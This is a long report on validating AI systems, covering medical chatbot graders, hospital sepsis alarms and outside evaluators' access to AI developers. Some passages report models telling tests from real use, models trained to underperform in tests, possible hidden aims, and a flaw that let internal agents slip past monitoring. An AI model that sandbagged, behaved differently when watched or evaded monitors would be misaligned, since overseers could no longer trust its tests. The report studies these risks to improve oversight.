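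When physicians still disagree despite clear wording, evaluators should publish the split instead of forcing a consensus. If two physicians reject a chatbot's answer, it is probably a mistake, but if only one does, the answer may match the other's judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for agreed and contested cases. A hospital that needs a yes or no can then apply its own rule. It might treat an answer as dangerous if any physician does, whereas NOHARM, the benchmark of specialist advice, counts an error as severe only if all three physicians do.

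### When expert judgement deserves trust

Physicians who agree with one another can still all be wrong. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it is worth trusting only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn those regularities.

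Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could spot life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about specific incidents, the nurses described cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Early in his career, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would succeed, but reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Even after seeing the reports, he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate, so an expert's confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

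Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate. Triage nurses get some feedback of this kind. They may learn whether a patient they rated as urgent was seriously ill, but they are less likely to hear about patients who went home. Physicians who grade chatbot answers get almost none, because no patient in a benchmark follows the advice, so they rely on what they learned from treating patients. Their judgement is therefore probably more reliable on whether a symptom is dangerous than on whether an answer would persuade a frightened person to go to hospital.

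A rival line of research has found that simple rules often beat experts in their own fields. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later covered 136 studies and found much the same. The advantage is usually modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put it at about 10% on average and found formulas substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies.

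Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment that helps explain why. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using personality test scores. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the scores the same way every time.

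These findings are a reason not to rely on experts' overall impressions, but experts are still necessary. Someone had to choose what to measure, and the researchers could check each forecast against a known outcome, whereas a test of medical advice usually has only physicians' opinions to check against. NOHARM takes account of both lines of research by combining physicians' ratings using a fixed formula. An AI grader that applied physicians' criteria consistently could in principle take account of both too.

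### Where automated graders match physicians

The strongest evidence for automated graders comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, which tested an AI assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, collected 1,285 exchanges between the assistant and 112 patients. Two physicians independently classified each exchange, first by whether the question was within the assistant's scope and then by whether the assistant responded properly. They discussed any disagreements, with a third physician if necessary.

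An AI grader then classified the same exchanges into four categories. It agreed with the physicians in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. The physicians had judged 27.8% of the assistant's responses to be wrong.

The paper's terms are easy to misread because Collaco and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive result. Their sensitivity of 94.6% is the share of right answers that the grader accepted. It wrongly flagged the other 5.4% (50 of 928). Their specificity of 90.2% is the share of wrong answers that it caught (322 of 357).

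The grader caught nine in ten of the assistant's errors, even though both were the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the grader might have been expected to overlook the same problems. It probably did this well because it had a step-by-step decision procedure, worked examples and approved medical guidance to check against. Collaco and colleagues refined the grader's instructions on 132 simulated questions, then used them unchanged on the real ones.

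Some of the automated grader's false flags may have been useful. Collaco and colleagues read the 50 correct answers it had flagged and found that half were flagged as vague or incomplete, and three for lacking a safety warning. They did not do the same analysis for the 35 wrong answers it accepted, although those matter more to patients.

AI graders have also done well in other studies where their task was narrow. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI grader and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 specific rubric items, though this figure is not corrected for chance. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a panel of AI graders agreed with expert panels better than a second group of human experts did, but the second group scored only 30 cases, while the AI panel's figures are based on 300 diagnoses.

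Automated graders do less well on some criteria than on others. Collaco and colleagues cite a comparison on questions from community health workers in which the best AI grader matched human evaluators on only four of 11 criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) discusses the same comparison and notes that pooling several graders brought only limited improvement. It recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

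Human experts' agreement also varies with the quality they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts agreed well on how much a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) but much less on how strongly it endorsed the user's position (0.40). If experts can't agree on a quality, there is no reliable standard for checking whether an automated grader measures it correctly.

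### When the choice of grader changes the result

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, had two AI graders apply the same rubric to the same answers, in which four models chose treatments for 40 invented patients with diseased blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 431 points out of 480, while GPT-4o gave it 273. Gemini ranked third of the four models on Claude's scores and last on GPT-4o's.

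Most of the gap seems to come from 15 answers in which Gemini mixed up the patients. Claude tended to give credit for good reasoning even when it concerned the wrong patient, while GPT-4o gave such answers almost no credit on several criteria. Dinc and Ardic consider both approaches defensible in principle. In a hospital, though, good advice about another patient's aneurysm is a serious error, and the rubric could have specified this in one extra line.

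No physician scored the answers, so the experiment shows that the graders differed but not how accurate either was. The total scores are better evidence than the reported intraclass correlation of 0.153, because Dinc and Ardic had not kept GPT-4o's case-by-case scores for two of the four models and had to reconstruct them from totals.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer models and did compare the graders with clinicians. Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and asked four models to reply. A good reply would acknowledge that something was missing or ask about it. The same four models then graded all the replies. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 64% of them. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it was the only grader and third when the other three models graded.

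Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab still found that graders tended to favour their own developer's model. Dinc and Ardic found the opposite, as each of their graders scored the other's answers above its own. Both studies used too few graders to show how common favouritism is. A developer can avoid this possible bias by using another company's grader.

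Two independent clinicians also judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the graders approved between 66% and 84%. All four graders approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of those and the more lenient one rejected five. Four graders that agree may therefore be making the same mistake, and adding a fifth might not help.

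The study was small, and the cuts often fell in the middle of a word, where real messages seldom end. The two clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.47). Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 graded clearly too generously.

### Turning expert reasoning into instructions

If graders interpret the same rubric differently, more detailed instructions may bring them closer to what the experts meant. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that sells AI evaluation, writes such instructions.

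Forum AI's interviewers show senior practitioners real AI outputs and ask what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small team turns the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards independently to a set of outputs, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrites it. After these steps, engineers adjust the AI grader until it reproduces the experts' labels, and they test it on outputs they did not use for the adjustments.

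The standards stay fixed while the engineers adjust the grader. Otherwise, the engineers could raise its score by redefining a good answer as whatever the grader can easily identify.

Forum AI has tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts using its standards agreed well on what type of source an answer cited (alpha 0.83) and acceptably on whether a government controlled that source (0.69). The finished grader identified poor sources much as the experts did (kappa 0.79). Two AI coding agents that had to devise their own rubrics had kappas of 0.03 and 0.30.

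This comparison favoured Forum AI's grader because the coding agents never saw the experts' labels and had only one round of revision, and because the experts' standards determined which sources counted as poor. It is good evidence that a capable model won't work out a profession's standards by itself, but it doesn't show whether the long interviews were necessary or whether a few hundred labelled examples would have done as well.

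Even the expert-guided grader was much weaker on whole answers, where its sourcing scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'. Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work for Forum AI, acknowledge that medicine or defence would need new experts and standards. Either field would also need its own validation.

### When errors are rare

More than a quarter of the responses in the Mayo study were wrong. A hospital would hope for far fewer errors from an assistant in routine use. If the grader's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of its flags would then be false alarms. The table applies those rates to 10,000 answers, 2% of them wrong.

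| | Mayo study | 10,000 answers, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 357 | 200 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 322 | about 180 |
| Wrong answers missed | 35 | about 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 50 | about 529 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 87% | 25% |

The grader is equally good in both columns. But when errors are rare, even the small share of right answers that it wrongly flags outnumbers the real errors. Physicians who expected most flags to be correct, as they were in the study, would find that three out of four were false alarms, and might start to dismiss the flags.

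The flags would still save physicians a great deal of work. They would read about 709 answers instead of 10,000 and see 180 of the 200 errors. About one in four flagged answers would contain an error, compared with one in 50 answers picked at random.

The grader is much less useful for estimating how often the assistant is wrong. Counting all 709 flags as errors would give an error rate of 7%, when the true rate is 2%. A hospital can correct for false flags only if it knows how common they are, and the Mayo study's 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate runs from 3.9% to 6.8%. Across that range, a count of 709 flags is consistent with an error rate anywhere from less than 0.5% to almost 4%.

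The calculation also assumes that the grader would still catch 90.2% of errors. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes has probably stopped making the obvious ones, and the grader may miss more of the subtle ones that remain.

### What practitioners must still check

Practitioners have to write or approve the criteria, because an AI grader will apply a bad criterion as consistently as a good one. They also have to label a set of answers from the system the hospital plans to use, so someone can measure the grader's errors on each criterion. They need to repeat the labeling when the developer replaces the system's model or the grader's. The Mayo figures, for example, apply only to one assistant and one grader with one set of instructions.

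The labelled set should include many dangerous errors. The Mayo grader's 90.2% catch rate covers errors ranging from incomplete advice to failure to send someone to hospital, so its catch rate for the worst errors could be much lower. If the assistant rarely makes dangerous errors, physicians can write examples and test the grader on them.

Once the grader is in use, physicians should read the answers that it flags and a random sample of those that it doesn't. The random sample would have to be large to show how many errors the grader misses. In the example, about 20 errors remain among 9,291 unflagged answers. A random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them, and finding none would show only that the error rate among unflagged answers was below about 1%, so the physicians couldn't tell whether the grader had missed 20 errors or 90. They would learn more by sampling heavily from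 unflagged answers about chest pain, medicines and other subjects where a missed error could kill someone.

Physicians should review some answers whatever the automated grader decides, including those on which physicians tend to disagree. Ideally the grader would identify these answers and leave them ungraded, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes it as unclear whether automated graders can detect when they lack a sufficient basis for a judgement. Until someone shows that they can, physicians will have to decide in advance which subjects to grade themselves.

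## Do results from validation studies hold up in real use?

Physicians who grade a chatbot's answers judge only the text, but a hospital needs to know what happens to patients, which also depends on people the test leaves out. A man whose chest has felt tight for two hours may tell the chatbot only that he is tired, and get good advice for tiredness that doesn't address his chest. He may get the right advice and ignore it, or follow wrong advice because the chatbot has always been right before. He may also live three hours from the nearest emergency department, which the physicians who set the reference labels didn't consider.

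Researchers can measure some of this by giving people a system to use and scoring the decisions they make with it.

### Physicians with an AI assistant

A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the NOHARM benchmark, describes an experiment of this kind, run in April 2026. The team recruited 101 US physicians, mostly from internal, family and emergency medicine, and gave each of them six of the benchmark's cases. Every physician wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked, including AI. The team varied the order and scored the 606 plans with the same expert ratings and automated grader it had used for the AI systems.

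Physicians did better when they could use AI, whether the assistant provided or a tool they chose themselves. But the team describes the gains as modest, and the assisted physicians still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

One reason is that many physicians barely used the assistant. All 101 had it for two cases, but only 72 sent it any message. Those 72 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and physicians who sent more didn't write better plans. Physicians also left out many appropriate actions that the assistant suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the assistant.

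That last comparison slightly favors the combination. Most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, so a longer list of actions has an advantage. The grader was also strict about unstated actions, which may have lowered the scores of physicians who took counselling or follow-up for granted. The trial therefore probably exaggerates how much worse the physicians' care would have been. It is still good evidence that a hospital can't expect its physicians to match an AI system's benchmark score just because they have access to the system.

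People can also trust AI too much. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex task that was beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

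Patients have less knowledge than physicians for judging a chatbot's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three physicians had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

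The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this last group, the control group, used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

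Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

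The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may overstate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The level of care has only one right answer, so the drop from 56% to 44% is a fairer comparison. For Llama 3, that difference could have been due to chance.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary on this trial and the Mount Sinai triage test, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. Chatbot users in the trial named fewer relevant conditions than the control group but were no more likely to choose the wrong care, so the trial supports the advice on diagnosis better than the advice on triage. The trial more strongly supports the narrower point that a developer shouldn't cite the 94.9% as evidence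 of what patients will get from its product.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also used an AI model to simulate patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and how hard a scenario was for them was only weakly related to how hard it was for real people. The same problem could affect the scripted replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose for triage tests, because a scripted patient leaves out only the information that the scriptwriter thought to leave out.

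The trial took place in 2024, and all three models are now old. Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already had nearly all the knowledge needed. A newer model might do better by prompting users for missing symptoms, but testing this would require another trial with real people.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Both trials used written cases. Hospitals have much longer experience with a simpler kind of AI that uses patients' records to predict who will develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released such a model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

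Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested the model on nearly 40,000 of the hospital's admissions and got 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alarm for almost one patient in five, and that only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

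Much of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can score well by detecting that a physician is already worried. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alarms that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

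Later tests of the sepsis model mostly supported Michigan's result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found a score of 0.65. In one of those studies, the score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. These hospitals particularly need a good alarm. Vendors' figures don't always fall this far, though. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's tool for spotting patients who are getting worse scored 0.79, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80.

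Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during routine use on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up in routine use.

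Even so, most alarms would have been false. Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and found that 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, over four months, the alarm would have caught about 800 of 1,345 patients with sepsis and flagged roughly 5,300 without it. The 1,345 exclude the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. If they are included, the alarm would have caught only about 42% of sepsis patients.

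The study may make the alarm look better than it is, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. An alarm can prompt those orders and so appear correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected doesn't count as missed. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes it less likely that alarms inflated the count but doesn't address the unsuspected cases. They also didn't measure whether the alarm saved lives.

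### Testing locally and watching afterwards

The sepsis studies show why a hospital should test a system on its own patients, even if others have already tested it well. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed a score of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients without knowing it.

The safest way to test a system locally is to run it silently, so that staff don't see its scores and the scores can't influence the treatment that researchers later use to judge them. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions this way, but the four health systems depended on the alarm for patient care. Instead, the old version kept running silently after the new one took over, which let the researchers compare the two.

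After deployment, the hospital has to collect most of the records, because it knows what happened to the patients. It needs to record the system's version, input and output, what staff did in response and how the patient fared. The developer has to tell the hospital whenever it changes the model. Konrad and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to set up monitoring after release, but that this monitoring is often missing. They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US, in which the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of the device in use.

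Some events should trigger a retest whatever the error rate. These include a new version of the model, but a change in the hospital can matter as much. If the laboratory becomes slower at returning blood counts, more patients will go without a reliable score from the sepsis model in their first hour. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, its mix of patients will differ from the mix in the original test.

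Konrad and colleagues argue that permission to use a system should come with triggers for withdrawing it, a named person who decides, and a record of how quickly that person acts. They don't propose specific thresholds, but choosing one means balancing quick detection against false alarms. Suppose a hospital sees 300 emergencies a month and accepts that its triage chatbot will miss 1% of them, or about three. If it suspends the chatbot after eight misses in a month, it will do so unnecessarily in about 1% of months while the true rate stays at 1%. If the true rate rises to 3%, misses will reach eight in about two months out of three, so the hospital will usually notice the problem fairly quickly. A threshold of five would detect the rise faster, but chance alone would trigger it in almost one month in five.

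This works only if the hospital finds out about the misses. A patient whom the chatbot wrongly sends home may go to another hospital or die at home, so someone has to follow up a random sample of the patients who were told they didn't need urgent care. A single death might also justify suspending the chatbot before the count reaches eight.

The hospital also needs a way to work without the system, or it may be unable to stop using it. By August 2025, three years after Epic released the better sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first one. Some may have tested it and found it worked well enough for their patients, as it did at one of Wong and colleagues' four sites. But hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally, and a hospital that doesn't measure errors has no reason to switch.

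One hospital's records can't show whether a problem is local or occurs everywhere. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, therefore propose collecting comparable evidence from many sites, including whether a tool saves staff time or creates extra work, and whether staff come to rely on it too much. They plan to have large panels of people work on realistic tasks, with stand-in tasks for dangerous subjects. People doing the stand-in tasks won't feel the fear of someone who is really ill, and neither did the participants in Bean and colleagues' trial.

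### Permission for one use at a time

Konrad and colleagues argue that whoever authorises AI should approve particular uses, never a model in general. An AI system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar, as the consultants found. They also argue that approval shouldn't depend on understanding how the model works internally. Regulators license surgeons without needing to know how their brains work. Surgeons pass exams, practise under supervision, answer for their mistakes, and can lose their licences.

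They set six conditions for a permitted use: a defined scope, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to challenge decisions, and triggers for withdrawal. Each condition scores 1 if met and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so high accuracy can't make up for missing monitoring. Many medical devices already on the US market would apparently fail under this rule.

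The rule separates uses that a general licence would treat alike. A nurse on a telephone line can check a chatbot's triage advice before passing it on, but a patient alone at home usually can't. A hospital might therefore let nurses use the chatbot but wait for follow-up data before letting patients use it alone at home.

The objection is that checking outputs works only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite evidence that it may not. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use nearly as well as people could, and other researchers have trained models to do badly on purpose in selected tests. If a model could hide a dangerous aim this way, its outputs might look fine until it acted, and inspecting its inner workings might be the only way to detect that aim.

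Konrad and colleagues agree that such inspection may be the most direct way to detect a hidden aim, but they don't think it should decide permission by itself. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal workings and how well the model's answers dealt with it. Detecting a problem inside a model therefore doesn't mean that anyone can fix it.

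This reply is convincing for the sepsis model, which only produces a number between 0 and 100 that a hospital can compare with what happens to the patient. It is less convincing for an AI agent that can change records or order drugs, because a single bad action could do harm before anyone checks it. The comparison with surgeons is also limited, because a fault in a widely used model can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, while a surgeon's bad habit affects her own patients.

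### An assurance test outside medicine

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for checking whether an organisation meets conditions like these. They tried it on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support. The procedure involves assigning responsibilities for each stage of a project, interviewing the people involved, and rating both the work and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

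The interviews revealed problems that testing the outputs would not have found. At the company, managers had pushed for the tagging tool largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, and they had little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never put it into use. At the housing agency, three teams had worked on the tool one after another, and one intended user on the staff couldn't find out how it affected the people seeking housing.

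These findings are useful, but they come from only 11 interviews and are weak evidence that the procedure works. Kim and colleagues ran the procedure themselves, and they had drafted its rating scale partly from interviews about the tagging tool. They count any assessor from outside the team responsible for the system as "third-party", so a colleague from another department could qualify. They also didn't interview anyone who needed housing.

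Most importantly, they collected no data, performance results or project documents from either organisation, so they tested only the half of the procedure that concerns how people work. The lowest grade on their own scale is for an assessor who has too little access to perform the evaluation. To learn whether the housing tool helps people find homes, an assessor would need to see the agency's records of who received housing with the tool and without it.

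## What access do outside evaluators need, and on what terms?

How much access outside evaluators need depends on the claim they are checking. They often have to get it from the AI developer, just as an assessor checking whether a housing tool helps people find homes needs records that only the agency holds. The table runs from the least access to the most, and each row gives a question that evaluators can't answer with the access in the row above.

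| Access | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | How often does the released chatbot send an emergency patient home? |
| A version without safeguards | Does the model lack dangerous knowledge, or does it only refuse to share it? |
| Model internals | Did the model behave well because it recognised a test? |
| Documents and logs | Has the fault already occurred in use, and did the developer's own tests catch it? |
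| Staff | What worries the people who built the safeguards that they haven't written down? |
| Live internal systems | Would the safeguards stop a model that broke the rules today? |

The Mount Sinai team found errors in ChatGPT Health's advice just by entering prompts on the product's website. But if a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, someone who sees only its answers can't tell whether it could. Some developers therefore give evaluators access to a version without the usual safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators that have used such a version include METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

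Model internals include the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity inside the model as it produces an answer. An evaluator with access to them can look for activity that occurs when the model recognises a test, try to suppress it, and see whether the model still behaves well. These methods are far from decisive. Anthropic has access to its own models' internals, but it disagreed with the UK AI Security Institute about whether newer Claude models had improved or had noticed they were being tested.

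Even complete access to a finished model doesn't show evaluators how the company trained and used it. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI has given outside labs early versions of its models since GPT-4, which lets them start testing sooner but doesn't show them the company's internal controls.

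Evaluators with access to live systems can find undocumented faults. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the monitoring software misclassify the activity of internal AI agents and become much less likely to check them. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

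The table ranks types of access by how much a developer gives up, which is a poor guide to how useful each type is. A hospital choosing a triage chatbot would probably learn more from the logs of 1,000 real conversations than from the model's weights.

### The AEF-1 conditions

Evaluators also need time and computing power to use their access. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, lists AEF-1 among its projects in *Governance*.

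Outside evaluators need access, resources, time, independent analysis and transparency, and a shortage of one can make the others useless. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 200. If she has the resources to collect only 50, her chance is 22%. A tight deadline can also limit how many answers she collects, and developers have reportedly demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

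AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, to protect independent analysis. The evaluator must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The completed checklist shows readers the conditions under which the evaluator produced a result.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist asks whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left the developer last month or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was talking to the company about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the checklist question. The standard also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor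 from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held.

Readers could learn about the job talks from METR's own published disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites, but METR had to volunteer more than the question required. The Forum could easily fix this by asking about recent jobs and pending offers. An evaluator's hope of being invited back would be harder to deal with. Wijk and colleagues admitted that this hope had affected their judgement calls when they wrote about OpenAI.

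The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls on developers to host several evaluation organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements. The letter also asks that evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and that their funding continue even if their findings are unflattering.

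### Seven choices for an embedded assessment

The letter followed several promises from chief executives. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

After these pledges, Charnock and colleagues identified seven choices that a developer and an evaluator must make before an embedded assessment begins. The table compares their recommendations with the terms of a pilot at OpenAI, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail.

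| Choice | Recommendation | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Selected internal tests of alignment |
| Information gathering | The systems, staff and documents available to employees who do similar work | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks |
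| Timing | Always present, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | Agreed in advance, with no payment to Transluce and OpenAI's approval of each embedded person |
| Disclosure | A detailed public report at least every quarter | One public report, with nothing about internal-only models |
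| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government | An OpenAI contact, then executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Charnock and colleagues' proposal and Transluce's pilot with OpenAI differ most in who has to justify a refusal. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to get whatever access they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. In the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will, however, publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

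Continuous assessment is useful for systems that change every few weeks, because an evaluator who stays can check whether last month's repair still works. It also makes the problem of friendly auditors worse. Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would lose some of the knowledge that makes a long stay worthwhile.

Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments, which the evaluator starts when she chooses, so the company can't put things in order beforehand. But preparation can reveal problems, as when Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering material for METR.

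The recommendation on how the company should respond to the report may matter most. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had fixed a problem quietly or not at all, which wasn't possible in the Belfer Center's study.

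### How far the companies have kept their promises

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Transluce, Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will set its own priorities within that run.

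Apollo Research planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they do it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms it would be supplementation, which can improve a developer's work but doesn't check it. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI started the programme without being forced to, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

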